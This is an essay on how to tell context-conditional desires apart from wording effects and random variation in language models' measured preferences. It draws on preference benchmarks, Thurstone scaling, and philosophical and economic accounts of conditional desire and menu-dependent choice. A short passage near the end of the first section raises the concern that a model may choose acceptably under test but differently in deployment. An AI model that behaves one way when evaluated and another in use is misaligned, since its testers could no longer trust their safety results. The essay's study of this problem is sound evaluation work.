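# Context-Conditional Desires and Genuine Instability in AI Preferences

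## Two ways a language model's preferences can vary

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Researchers study these models' preferences mostly by offering them two options at a time and recording which one they take. A preference or desire here means a disposition to choose, and saying that a model has one does not imply that the model is conscious. The choices are often inconsistent. A model may take an option in one test and reject it in the next, sometimes because the situation has changed in a way that matters and sometimes because of phrasing or chance.

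Suppose one model gives short answers whenever a programmer asks for a code review and long ones whenever a student asks for a tutorial, however they phrase the request. Another model handles only code reviews. It replies in two lines when asked to "choose the worst bug and explain it", but writes a full page when asked to "pick the worst bug and explain it".

If a tester collects a hundred answers from each model, fifty under each condition, half of each model's answers will be short. Many studies report a *consistency score*, a single number for how often a model's answers agree across repeated or varied questions. If the answers are pooled across conditions, both models score about the same as a coin toss. The pooled score leaves out what explains the split, which is the task for one model and the verb for the other. Both models are predictable once that detail is included, but only the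 task-dependent pattern makes sense as a preference, because the task affects how useful a short answer is and swapping "choose" for "pick" does not. A programmer who wrote the code needs to hear what is wrong with it, while a student needs to see the steps.

How much a model writes beyond what is needed can vary with the task. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, sent 76 models 304 requests for which a very short answer is enough, and counted the characters beyond a minimal sufficient reply. GPT-5.2 had a median excess of 190 characters on vague or empty messages and 21 on one-line coding requests. GPT-4.1 mini showed the opposite pattern, with 30 on vague or empty messages and 155 on coding requests. This contrast disappears when the scores are averaged over the benchmark's three categories (the third is short factual questions), which gives 87 for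 GPT-5.2 and 76 for GPT-4.1 mini, with overlapping margins of error. Neither pattern necessarily reflects a desire, since a habit of wrapping code in explanation would produce the same lengths.

### Terms

The model that keeps code reviews short has a *context-conditional desire*, which is a desire for something given that a condition holds. In this case, the model wants brevity given that the task is a code review. (Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire conditional.) The condition is part of the *circumstances*, the facts of the situation in which the model chooses, such as the task, the audience, the stakes and who is asking. Most differences in circumstances are irrelevant. A *relevant difference* is one that affects what the options are worth to the chooser.

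*Genuine instability* is variation in a model's choices that no relevant difference in circumstances explains. Some of it is *wording effects*, which are repeatable changes in choice caused by phrasing, format or option order when the question's meaning stays the same, as with the "choose" and "pick" model. The rest is *random variation*, where the same model chooses differently when given the identical prompt again.

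Wording effects can be very large. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a test of how far assertive statements in a prompt sway a model's answers, includes 48 items in Twi, a language of Ghana. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, selected the target answer on 34 of them (70.8%) under the original prompt and on 2 (4.2%) under a paraphrase. This counts as a wording effect only if the paraphrase kept the meaning, which testers can misjudge. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), Riasat had three models select 20 genes from a list of 127, using two prompts that the paper describes as semantically equivalent. One prompt told the model to weigh effect size and statistical evidence together. The other told it to rank primarily by effect size and use the statistics only to break ties. On a scale from 0 (no shared genes) to 1 (identical lists), the overlap between the two selections was 0.08 for Gemini 3, 0.74 for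 GPT-5.2 and 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5. Riasat reports this as high sensitivity to wording, but grants that the prompts may have shifted the criteria. The criteria plainly did shift, so Gemini may have changed its list simply because it followed the new instruction, while Claude selected the same genes even though the instruction had changed.

A pattern of choices can also be repeatable without being a desire. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models book hotels in New York and presented every task twice, with the options in swapped order the second time. Five of the models, all small, chose whichever hotel came earlier in the list between 88% and 100% of the time, almost regardless of price, stars or reviews. Such a model looks steady if the options always appear in the same order, but it usually books the other hotel when they are swapped. Kireyev treats this as a failure mode and does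 not estimate preferences for these five models.

### How researchers question a model

A model's prompt is everything it receives before it answers. In a commercial product, the prompt usually begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company that runs the product, followed by the user's message. A system prompt can change the circumstances, for instance by telling the model that its readers are children. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) compared bare questions with the same questions inside a task, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The bare questions produced their own pattern of choices, which was often an outlier, so leaving out the system prompt does not make a test neutral.

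The model's answer comes out of a calculation followed by a draw. For every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, the model computes a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and samples from them. If only the answers "A" and "B" are in play, with scores *a* and *b*, the probability of "A" is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)/τ))

where τ is the *temperature*, a setting that the tester can usually adjust. Say "A" leads by one point. At temperature 1.0 the model answers "A" 73% of the time, at 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and at 0.1 more than 99.99%. At zero the software simply takes the highest score, and random variation all but vanishes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) makes the economic reading of this formula explicit, with the scores as utilities and the temperature as the size of the random part.

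Lowering the temperature does not remove wording effects. Kireyev ran the hotel test at temperature zero, and the five position-bound models still chose by position. Varying the temperature can also help show where variation comes from. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash favours the higher of two numbers in 70% of comparisons at temperature 1.0, 69% at 0.7 and 70% at 0.1. If chance had produced the remaining 30%, that share should have shrunk at lower temperatures. Those choices more likely depend on the particular pair or on how the prompt presents it.

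An *elicitation method* is the kind of question or task that a researcher uses to measure a preference. The most common is the *forced pairwise choice*, in which the model must pick one of two options, over many pairs. Ratings and prices are alternatives. Many later studies follow the design that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used in *Utility Engineering*. Their prompt describes two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, labels them A and B, asks "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allows only the letter as a reply. They sampled most prompts ten times at temperature 1.0, put each outcome in both positions and combined the counts. This method can take many queries. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) compared 144 scenarios, which make 10,296 pairs, and needed 102,960 calls to the model at ten queries per pair.

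Forcing a choice stops the model from hedging, but it also makes a model with no preference choose an option. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this explains much of the tendency to favour one position. When they offered GPT-4o a car or $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. With $10,000 on offer it took the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it took the car. Because the tendency disappears once the options differ enough in value, it looks like a way of expressing indifference, and combining the two orders turns it into the 50–50 split that indifference should produce. Kireyev's five models do not fit this account well, since they kept choosing the first position across hotels priced from $45 to $1,650 a night. Favouring one position can therefore have different explanations, and a tester has to vary the options' values as well as their order to separate them.

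Researchers also distinguish *stated preference*, what a model says it prefers, from *revealed preference*, what its choices show it prefers. They disagree about whether a hypothetical choice counts as stated or revealed. Mazeika and colleagues use both terms for the same forced choices.

### From choice rates to utilities

Counts of this kind say how often one outcome beats another. To place all the outcomes on one scale, many studies borrow a model from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who developed it for people comparing things like samples of handwriting. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, began from the fact that one person judges the same pair differently on different occasions. He supposed that the perceived value of each item fluctuates around a typical level, more widely for some items than for others. In the version for language models, each outcome *x* has a utility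 μ(x), its average value, and a noise term σ(x), the spread around that average. If the fluctuations are independent and follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a value. A wide gap in utility pushes the choice rate toward 100%, and noise in either outcome pulls it back toward 50%.

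Take three outcomes: the model receives an umbrella, a bicycle or a sealed parcel. The choice rates are invented.

| Comparison | Choice rate |
|---|---|
| Bicycle over umbrella | 92% |
| Parcel over umbrella | 74% |
| Bicycle over parcel | 50% |

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so we can set the umbrella's utility to 0 and its noise to 1. That leaves a utility and a noise term for each of the other two outcomes, and three rates cannot determine these four unknowns. Thurstone pointed out that separate noise terms require at least four items. With three, the tester has to make an assumption, such as that the bicycle's noise is also 1.

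The bicycle's rate of 92% corresponds to 1.405 on the normal curve, and multiplying by √(1² + 1²), or 1.414, gives it a utility of 1.99. The parcel splits evenly with the bicycle, so its utility is also 1.99. The parcel's rate against the umbrella is 74%, which corresponds to 0.643. The combined noise must therefore be 1.99/0.643, or 3.09, which gives the parcel a noise term of √(3.09² − 1²), about 2.9. On average the parcel is worth as much as the bicycle, but its value varies almost three times as much.

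The rates follow a case in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (Thurstone, 1927), where two specimens of equal merit beat a third at different rates because one of them is harder to judge. A tester who assumed equal noise everywhere would get contradictory values for the parcel, 0.91 from the 74% rate and 1.99 from the even split with the bicycle.

With hundreds of outcomes, no set of values matches every rate exactly, so the software searches for the closest match. Mazeika and colleagues use how close that match is to measure how coherent a model's preferences are. Suppose the model takes the bicycle whenever the prompt mentions a commute and the parcel whenever it mentions a birthday. Pooled in equal numbers, those answers give 50%, the same figure as a toss-up, so the fit treats a strict rule as noise. There is evidence that real data contain more order than the noise terms allow for.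 Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open models and found circular choices (A over B, B over C, C over A) that independent noise around one ranking could not explain, even within a single wording and option order.

### What depends on the distinction

People who want to predict a model's behaviour need to know which kind of variation they are seeing. They need to describe the circumstances if it is a conditional desire, test many phrasings if it is a wording effect, and take enough samples to estimate a rate if it is random. Even utilities that closely fit a model's pairwise choices may not predict its other behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities that predicted unseen choices with more than 85% accuracy in all 28 cases, yet reports a gap between those utilities and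 what models did when a favoured outcome depended on the quality of their work. For safety tests, the danger is that a model chooses acceptably under test conditions but not in use, and Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a guarantee obtained under one framing gives limited assurance under another. Testers cannot tell from a low consistency score whether they face that danger or only a sensitivity to synonyms. The distinction also matters to people who ask whether any of a model's preferences should affect how humans treat it. A choice that changes when "choose" is replaced with "pick" gives them little reason to respect it, whereas a conditional desire is at least a candidate, provided they take its condition into account. It is only a candidate because a model may answer differently in a new context just because it guesses that the user expects something else, a possibility that Trhlik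 and colleagues leave open.

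## What makes a desire conditional

Suppose a user notices that a model keeps its code reviews short, and concludes that it wants brevity in code reviews. That could mean four different things:

- **A context-conditional desire.** Given that the task is a code review, the model wants the reply to be brief.
- **A desire that a rule hold.** The model wants the statement "if this is a code review, it is brief" to be true.
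- **A desire to serve the reader.** The model wants to give readers what they need, and expects that people who ask for code reviews need short ones.
- **A passing desire.** Reviewing code produces a wish for brevity in the model, and the wish is gone once the model is doing something else.

A programmer who pastes in code would get the same short reply in all four cases. Philosophers and linguists have studied people's conditional desires in some detail, so starting with people makes it easier to see how the four cases differ.

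### Satisfied, frustrated or cancelled

The standard view, as Shaw (2020) calls it in *Desire and Satisfaction*, is that a desire relates a person to one proposition, meaning a statement that is true or false. The desire is satisfied if the proposition is true and frustrated otherwise. The philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley argued in 2008 that this view cannot be right. Shaw reconstructs their argument with a man called Tom, who wants to eat but then loses the desire. If he eats anyway to avoid offending his host, the standard view implies that his earlier desire was satisfied. If he goes to bed without eating, it implies that the desire was frustrated. McDaniel and Bradley think both implications are plainly wrong.

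One repair is to move the condition into the proposition, so that Tom wants it to be true that if he still wants to eat, he eats. But in elementary logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so a pill that removed Tom's appetite would satisfy his desire as well as dinner would. Other philosophers have proposed subtler conditional propositions, and McDaniel and Bradley give counterexamples to many of them.

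On their account, a desire has two propositions, an object and a condition. While the condition holds, the desire can be satisfied or frustrated. If the condition fails, the desire is cancelled. They compare this to a conditional bet. Someone who puts £10 on a horse on condition that it rains neither wins nor loses on a dry day, because the bet is off. *Desires with Presuppositions* (Chappell, 2008) illustrates the idea with a child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas. Since there is no Santa, nothing that happens at Christmas satisfies or frustrates the child's desire. Unconditional desires also fit the account, with a condition that is trivially true.

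Tom's case is harder to analyze because his desire is conditional on his still having that desire, which is itself conditional. Shaw points out that McDaniel and Bradley adopt a more complex analysis to handle this. The code review case is easier because its condition is a fact about the task. If the user asks for a tutorial instead halfway through, a context-conditional desire for brevity is cancelled and gives the model no reason to shorten the tutorial or steer the user back to the review.

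A desire can seem conditional when it isn't. Chappell discusses a student's example of wanting tea on condition that there is sugar. He thinks this is more plausibly a desire for tea and sugar together, because a person with no sugar has missed out on something. A model could similarly want there to be code reviews and for them to be brief, in which case a day without code reviews would leave its desire unfulfilled.

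A desire can also be outweighed without being cancelled. McDaniel and Bradley suggested that an ordinary desire for Bob to be happy is conditional on his happiness not having terrible consequences, such as a billion deaths. Chappell objects that he would still want Bob to be happy, and would lament Bob's unhappiness, but would want even more to avoid the deaths. In a reply under Chappell's post, Bradley agreed that outweighing was the better description. Similarly, a model that writes a long review on request may still have a desire for brevity.

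Sometimes what looks like a condition is only an unexamined assumption. In *Theorizing about Desire* (2008), Chappell reports the philosopher Liz Harman's suggestion that children who want to be firemen when they grow up may have an unconditional desire and assume that they will still want this as adults. Chappell prefers to call the desire conditional, because that explains why an adult who has lost interest in fires is no worse off for working in a bank. For a model, the assumption might be that whoever asks for a code review already knows the code.

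### Shaw's defence of the standard view

Shaw thinks the puzzle about Tom rests on an ambiguity in "satisfied". It can mean that what Tom desired came true, or that his desire ended in the normal way, as hunger does when someone has eaten enough but not when they take a pill to stop it. When Tom eats out of politeness, what he had wanted comes true, but eating does not end his hunger, because it had already ended. His desire is therefore satisfied in the first sense and not in the second, which seems contradictory only if "satisfied" changes its meaning partway through the argument.

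Shaw treats the case where Tom goes to bed the same way. If "frustrated" just means "not satisfied", Shaw sees nothing wrong with saying that Tom's desire was frustrated. If it means that Tom felt frustrated, defenders of the standard view can say "unsatisfied" instead.

This reply works for hunger, but it helps less with the code review case. Shaw discusses desires conditional on their own persistence, and allows that McDaniel and Bradley's account may have advantages for other puzzles. When a task turns out to be a tutorial, the condition fails, but the model's wish for brief reviews can remain. A defender of the standard view would probably explain why a long tutorial does not frustrate this wish by saying that the model wants a single proposition to be true, the rule that its reviews are brief. Linguists have found a problem with treating every conditional desire this way.

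### Wanting something if

Von Fintel, in *Conditional desires*, distinguishes three readings of sentences that combine "if" and "want". "If April lives in Bolivia, she wants to live in Bolivia" is about the desires April has if she lives there, which may differ from those she would have elsewhere. This reading corresponds to the passing desire. "If the door is opened, we want the light to go on" can express a desire for a rule connecting the door to the light. The third reading, which von Fintel calls restricted, matches a context-conditional desire.

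His roulette example shows why the restricted reading is different from wanting a rule to hold. Suppose that Dawn most wants 11 to come up and, if it doesn't, wants an even number. On the analysis von Fintel starts from, a person wants something if it is true in all the best outcomes among those the person considers possible. Call the possible outcomes D. The two readings of "if P, she wants Q" are then

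Rule: Best(D) ⊆ (if P, then Q)

Restricted: Best(D ∩ P) ⊆ Q

where ⊆ means "all of these are among". Dawn's best outcomes are those in which 11 comes up. In all of them, "if it isn't 11, it's even" is true by elementary logic, because it is 11. But "if it isn't 11, it's odd" is true in them for the same reason, so on the rule reading Dawn would want both. The restricted reading sets aside the outcomes in which 11 comes up and asks which of the remaining ones are best for her. Those are all even. A model that would most like to write tutorials presents the same problem. All its best outcomes contain no code review, so they are silent about whether it wants reviews to be brief or long.

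Linguists disagree about where the restricted reading comes from. Blumberg and Holguín (2018), in *Embedded Attitudes*, argue that verbs like "want" can themselves be restricted by another proposition in the sentence. The restriction does not require an "if". A host who cannot see the deck might say, "Either the deck is crowded or I regret not inviting more people." The regret concerns only the case where the deck is not crowded.

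Von Fintel also describes a way to keep the rule reading by changing the meaning of "if". On this proposal, the conditional is neither true nor false when its condition fails, and "want" ranks only the outcomes in which the conditional is true or false. This gives the same result as the restricted reading and closely resembles calling off a bet when its condition fails.

Von Fintel and Pasternak (2025), in *Attitudes, aboutness, and indirect restriction*, argue that these sentences are regular conditionals and that the restriction comes from what the sentence is about. Pasternak previously held that the "if" clause restricts "want" directly. All of these accounts accept that the restricted reading exists, so a tester can use the distinction without settling how grammar produces it.

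Their paper has a more practical lesson about phrasing questions. "If Laura becomes a zombie, she wants you to shoot her" is naturally read as a claim about what Laura wants now. "If Laura became a zombie, she would want you to shoot her" is about what she would want as a zombie. Similarly, "If the next task is a code review, do you want it to be short?" is about what a model wants now, whereas "If this were a code review, would you want it to be short?" may require the model to predict a desire it does not have yet. A model can answer the two questions differently without having unstable preferences, because the questions mean different things.

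Conditions can also involve likelihood. Lennertz (2021) discusses an intention to go to a baseball game if it is *likely* that Kershaw, a pitcher, will play. A model often has to guess what kind of task it has received, so it might want to be brief if the task is probably a code review. Its choices would then depend on how much evidence the prompt provides about the task, even when the task is the same.

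### Desirability under a supposition

Decision theorists put numbers on conditional desires. The philosopher Richard Bradley (not to be confused with Ben Bradley) measures how desirable B is on the supposition that A is true with the formula

V(B|A) = V(AB) − V(A)

where V(A) is the desirability of A, and V(AB) is the desirability of A and B together. As Richard Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, explains, this isolates the difference that B makes once A is taken for granted. The desirability of getting wet given that it rains leaves out how good or bad the rain is, much as the probability of getting wet given rain leaves out how likely rain is.

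Let A be "the task is a code review" and B be "the reply is brief". Two invented models each assign equal probability to brief and long reviews, so for each model V(A) is halfway between the value of a brief review and the value of a long one.

| | Brief review, V(AB) | Long review | Any review, V(A) | Brevity given a review, V(B\|A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Model 2 | −4 | −8 | −6 | 2 |

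The two models have equally strong conditional desires for brevity, but Model 1 values having a code review to do above zero and Model 2 values it below zero. Zero is the value of a proposition that is true whatever happens, so Model 1 welcomes the news that it has a review to do and Model 2 does not. Given a choice between the review and a task worth zero, Model 1 would choose the review and Model 2 would choose the other task. We therefore cannot infer from a model's conditional desire for brevity whether it wants to do code reviews.

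Under the formula, V(A|A) is always zero. Once we suppose that the task is a code review, the fact that it is one adds no further value. The decision theorist James Joyce objects that something can be good or bad even when we take it as given. He prefers an absolute measure, on which the desirability of brevity given a review is the value of the whole situation (6 for Model 1 and −4 for Model 2). He also thinks choosing requires comparisons across suppositions. His example is someone deciding whether to go birding or surfing without knowing if a friend will bring binoculars or a wetsuit.

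Suppose that in the example birding is worth 10 with binoculars and 2 with a wetsuit, while surfing is worth 1 with binoculars and 8 with a wetsuit. Whatever the person decides, the friend has a 60% chance of bringing binoculars and a 40% chance of bringing a wetsuit. Birding is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, and surfing 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 8 = 3.8. On Richard Bradley's measure, binoculars given birding are worth 10 − 6.8 = 3.2, and a wetsuit given surfing is worth 8 − 3.8 = 4.2. The wetsuit improves surfing by more than the binoculars improve birding, but birding is still the better choice.

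Richard Bradley and Joyce agree on how to make this choice. Bradley replies that the calculation only requires the person to value four complete situations from their present point of view, so it involves no comparison across suppositions. He also grants that absolute measures can be of interest. They disagree mostly about which quantity should count as a conditional desire, and a tester can use both quantities. The relative measure shows whether a model favours brevity within code reviews, while predicting which task the model will take requires the value of the whole situation.

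Some philosophers would say that even a stable preference of this kind falls short of a desire. Chappell notes that, for McDaniel and Bradley, a conditional desire implies a preference for the object when the condition holds, but the preference does not imply the desire. Someone stuck with a craving for chocolate would do better to have some, but they need not now desire chocolate on condition that they crave it. When asked what a desire adds to the preference, Bradley called it something "warmer", like an urge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly associates desire with feelings and thoughts as well as actions, so someone who desires tea typically feels an urge to get it. Tests based on choices can detect only the preference. That is enough if "desire" means a disposition to choose, but not to settle whether a model has anything like an urge.

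### What the readings predict

The table shows what would follow from each desire if nothing else influenced the model. One of these, the desire for brief code reviews as a package, is easy to confuse with the context-conditional desire.

| What the model wants | When it can choose its task | When the reader of a review wants detail | When it sets the length of a future review during a tutorial |
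|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity, given a code review | No prediction | Still wants brevity | Chooses short |
| The rule "if it is a review, it is brief" | Avoids reviews that have to be long | Still wants brevity | Chooses short |
| Brief code reviews, as a package | Seeks out brief reviews | Still wants brevity | Chooses short |
| To serve the reader | Chooses the task that helps most | Wants detail | Chooses what that reader needs |
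| Brevity, but only while reviewing | No prediction | Still wants brevity | Has no preference |

The task choices depend on how a model with each desire ranks a brief review, a long review and no review. Only a long review breaks the rule, so a model that cares about the rule has no reason to prefer a brief review to none. If company policy required 2,000-word reviews, that model would rather write a tutorial. A model that wants the combination of writing a review and keeping it brief ranks a brief review above the other two options. A model with the context-conditional desire ranks brief reviews above long ones, but the desire does not determine where it ranks writing no review.

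One comment under Chappell's post tries to fill this gap by claiming that people with a conditional desire prefer satisfying it to having it cancelled. A model that wants to be brief in reviews would then seek out brief reviews. This seems too strong, since people who want water when they are thirsty do not usually try to become thirsty. Without this claim, a model's seeking or avoiding reviews is evidence of some further desire, but it cannot show that the desire for brevity is unconditional. The further desire might have nothing to do with reviews, as when a model picks the shorter of two tedious tasks.

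Telling the model that the reader wants detail is a better test of whether it wants brevity for the reader's sake. A long reply is not decisive, though, because the model may still want brevity but want to follow instructions more. A tester could instead offer it two reviews, one shorter than the other, and say that the reader would find them equally useful. A model that wants brevity in code reviews has a reason to choose the shorter one, while a model that only wants to serve the reader does not. Even then, if the model switches to detail on request, someone can still say that it wants brevity when it reviews code for a reader who has not asked for detail, because any pattern of choices can be called conditional if enough conditions are added.

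Passing desires are the hardest to separate from context-conditional ones. Both produce brief replies during a code review, so the tester has to ask about reviews while the model is doing something else. Shaw's discussion of reasons suggests what to look for. A wish to swim by moonlight gives nobody a reason to arrange a swim once the wish has passed, but Alice's wish to have a Bowie song played at her funeral still gives her executor a reason to play it. Similarly, a model with a context-conditional desire should be willing, in the middle of a tutorial, to give up something small to keep a later review short, while a model with a passing desire should not. But the question has to mention a code review, and that mention becomes part of the prompt, which may be enough to produce the passing desire the tester was trying to avoid.

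Most existing tests do not distinguish between the rows of the table, because they assign the task and measure the reply. For example, Borisov and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 replies briefly to one-line coding requests, but this is compatible with every row.

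## Which differences in circumstances can justify a change of preference

The defence "it depends on the context" works for any set of choices, however erratic, if the context can include anything at all. Suppose a tester offers a model three tasks, two at a time. It takes a code review over a tutorial, a tutorial over a translation, and a translation over a code review. No ranking of the tasks fits, since the first two choices put the code review above the translation and the third puts it below. But the tester can split the code review into two options, according to the menu it came from, and then a ranking exists:

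review (offered with a tutorial) > tutorial > translation > review (offered with a translation)

This relabelling removes the cycle without changing anything the model did. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, points out that it works on any such cycle. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, generalise it by replacing every option *x* with the pair (*x*, *K*), where *K* is the context that offered it. Each pair then appears in only one context, so no two choices can conflict, and any choices the model makes will fit the claim that it chooses by a ranking.

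### Broome's rule and the Humean objection

The philosopher John Broome illustrates the problem with a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains. His preferences form a cycle, which disappears if "staying home" is split into two outcomes, one cowardly and one not.

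Maurice seems reasonable. Filipović compares him with Herb, an investor who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. If buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault and buying it when the alternative is Volkswagen count as different outcomes, Herb has a ranking too, so having a ranking cannot be what makes Maurice reasonable.

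Broome holds that outcomes count as different only if some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice can be such a difference because it can make staying home a worse outcome, but the mere presence of Volkswagen on the list cannot be one.

*Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome, 1993) explains why followers of David Hume have a reason to resist this rule. They believe that no single preference is irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as cycles. Broome's rule implies that Herb's preference for Fiat-offered-with-Renault over Fiat-offered-with-Volkswagen is irrational by itself, which a Humean cannot accept. Without some such rule, though, the ban on cycles rules out no pattern of choices. Broome concludes that moderate Humeans must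 either accept every pattern of choices as rational or give up Humeanism.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, replies on the Humean's behalf. Decision theory starts from a description of the options that is meant to include everything the chooser cares about, and a cycle is still irrational given that description. How to arrive at the description is a question for a separate theory, and a moderate Humean need not have a view about that theory. Filipović objects that Herb does care which shares appear together, so a full description of his options would include this and his cycle would disappear. Mamou's reply may succeed in defending the moderate Humean, but it does not help a tester, who must first find out what the model cares about.

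Broome's rule is also hard to apply. In a variation by Filipović, Maurice expects that if he stayed home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having turned down the real ones. We can't easily tell whether feeling silly makes it rational to treat this as a different outcome unless we already know whether Maurice's preference makes sense.

If a tester counts a difference as relevant when it affects how much the chooser values the options, the tester does not have to judge the chooser's values. Under this standard, Herb's change of preference is justified, provided that he really does hate the pairing. The tester then needs evidence that the difference matters to the chooser and that nobody introduced it afterwards to make the choices look consistent.

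### Choices that rightly depend on the menu

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In one of Sen's examples, a guest at a party takes a pear from a tray that holds several pears and one apple. He would have taken an apple if there had been two. This pattern violates Chernoff's condition, a basic rule of choice theory: someone who rejects one option in favour of another should not choose the rejected option from a larger menu that still contains the other. The guest has a good reason to violate it, because taking the last apple is rude.

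In another of Sen's examples, a woman accepts an invitation to coffee from a man she met a few hours ago. He then adds that they could also smoke marijuana, and she goes home instead. She learned something about him from the new option. Luce and Raiffa described a similar case in 1957, in which a restaurant customer orders fish when the menu lists only fish and steak, but switches to steak when he learns that the kitchen also has snails and frog's legs. In his experience only good restaurants serve those, and he trusts only good restaurants to cook steak.

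*Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) separates these cases. The guest's criterion refers to the menu itself, because whether an apple is the last one depends on what else is on the tray. The diner's criterion is the quality of the steak, which has nothing to do with snails, and the menu only gives him information about it. If a trusted friend had told him the restaurant was good, he should have ordered steak from the short menu too, whereas no information about the apple would make it polite for the guest to take the last one.

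A tester can use the same check on a model. Suppose the model picks a two-line review over a one-page review, but switches to the one-page review when a ten-page review is also available. The ten-page option may suggest that the user wants thoroughness. If so, the model should stop switching when the system prompt states how much detail the user wants. If it still switches, it may just favour the middle option, a habit that psychologists have found in people and call the compromise effect.

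Bhattacharyya and colleagues also show how to redescribe options without excusing every change of preference. They treat apples from two trays as the same option unless the trays differ in a feature that the chooser's criterion refers to. For example, five trays might hold the same pears and from one to five apples. If the apples on each tray count as a different option, no pattern of choices is inconsistent. If the criterion is politeness, there are only two apple options, the last apple and an apple that leaves others behind. A guest who takes an apple from the trays with two and five apples but a pear from the tray with three is then inconsistent. Bhattacharyya and colleagues still agree with Sen that choices alone do not reveal which criterion to use.

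### Separating the options from the frame

Economists who judge people's welfare by their choices have to decide what those people were choosing between. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes a choice situation as a pair (*X*, *d*), where *X* is the set of objects on offer and *d* is an "ancillary condition", which other economists call a frame. A frame is a feature of the setting, such as which option is the default or how the information is presented, that may affect the choice but that the economist does not count when evaluating the result. Bernheim and Rangel accept that almost any such feature could be treated as part of the objects in *X* instead. But if every feature were, each object would be available in only one decision problem, and past choices would give little guidance about new ones.

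They suggest separating features of the options from features of the choice situation by asking what would change if someone else made the choice. If a planner has to give a person a red car or a green one, each car's colour is the same whoever chooses, so colour is a feature of the car. The time at which the person would have chosen does not carry over to the planner's choice. Similarly, if a user chose between two replies instead of a model, the order in which the model's prompt listed them would no longer apply, but a reply that was a code review would still be one.

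This test would misclassify some good reasons. Sen's guest would not be rude if the host handed him the last apple. His politeness concerns the act of choosing, so the test would count it as part of the frame. The test would treat a model's reasons the same way if the model declined to write a student's essay but had no objection to the student reading one by somebody else. Bernheim and Rangel want guidance for planners who choose on other people's behalf, and they accept that analysts may disagree about what belongs in the frame.

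When choices conflict across frames, one method counts *x* as unambiguously chosen over *y* only if the person never chooses *y* while *x* is available. If the objects are just "short reply" and "long reply", the model that writes short code reviews and long tutorials has no unambiguous choice between them. If the task is part of the object, the model has two unambiguous choices, since it always takes the short review over the long one and the long tutorial over the short one. Including the verb in the object would likewise give two unambiguous choices to the model that writes two lines after "choose" and a page after "pick". The tester must therefore decide which features are relevant before applying the method.

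### Context that changes what motivates

Dietrich and List describe how context affects a choice in more detail. They treat each option as a bundle of properties, only some of which motivate the chooser. Let P(*x*, *K*) be all the properties that option *x* has in context *K*, and M(*K*) the properties that motivate the chooser in that context. The chooser then perceives the option as

x_K = P(x, K) ∩ M(K)

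which contains the properties that the option has and that also matter to the chooser there. The chooser takes the option whose bundle comes highest in a ranking of bundles that stays the same across contexts.

Two of their characters choose fruit from a basket. Polite Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of its kind and otherwise wants a big one. She takes an apple when the basket holds two small apples and one big banana, because she ranks "small and polite" above "big". Weak-willed William does the same until someone adds a small chocolate-covered pear. The smell makes him forget his manners, and he takes the banana, while Pauline would still take an apple.

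The context matters to Pauline because it affects whether taking a fruit is polite, and she always cares about politeness. Dietrich and List call this context-relatedness. William's case is one of context-variance, in which the context changes which properties he cares about. Dietrich and List suggest that framing effects are usually cases of context-variance, but they don't claim that context-variance is always irrational.

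Broome (1993) draws a similar distinction in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, where he criticises welfare economists for confusing the causes of preferences with their objects. The chocolate causes William to prefer the banana, but it is not what he wants or his reason for wanting the banana. A model that desires brevity only while it reviews code is like William. A model that always cares whether a reply's length suits the task is more like Pauline, though it might write exactly the same reviews.

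Dietrich and List acknowledge that several explanations of this kind can fit the same choices, and they set two requirements to limit them. Anyone who says that different properties motivate the chooser in two contexts must identify a difference between the contexts. They must also list the properties that could plausibly matter, excluding, for example, whether a yoghurt's label has an even number of letters. If the list includes a separate property for every option in every context, the theory fits any choices, and the redescription problem returns.

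### Five marks of a relevant difference

These accounts suggest five marks a tester could look for. The table applies them to the code review model, the "choose" and "pick" model, and a model that picks its reply lengths at random.

| Mark | Short when the task is a code review | Short when the request says "choose" | Random lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature gives a reason that bears on the options | Yes | No | No |
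| The model endorses it on reflection | Has to be asked | Has to be asked | No feature to endorse |
| The pattern extends to new cases of the same kind | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changing the feature alone changes the choice | Yes | Yes | No |
| The rule is much shorter than the list of cases | Yes | Yes | No |

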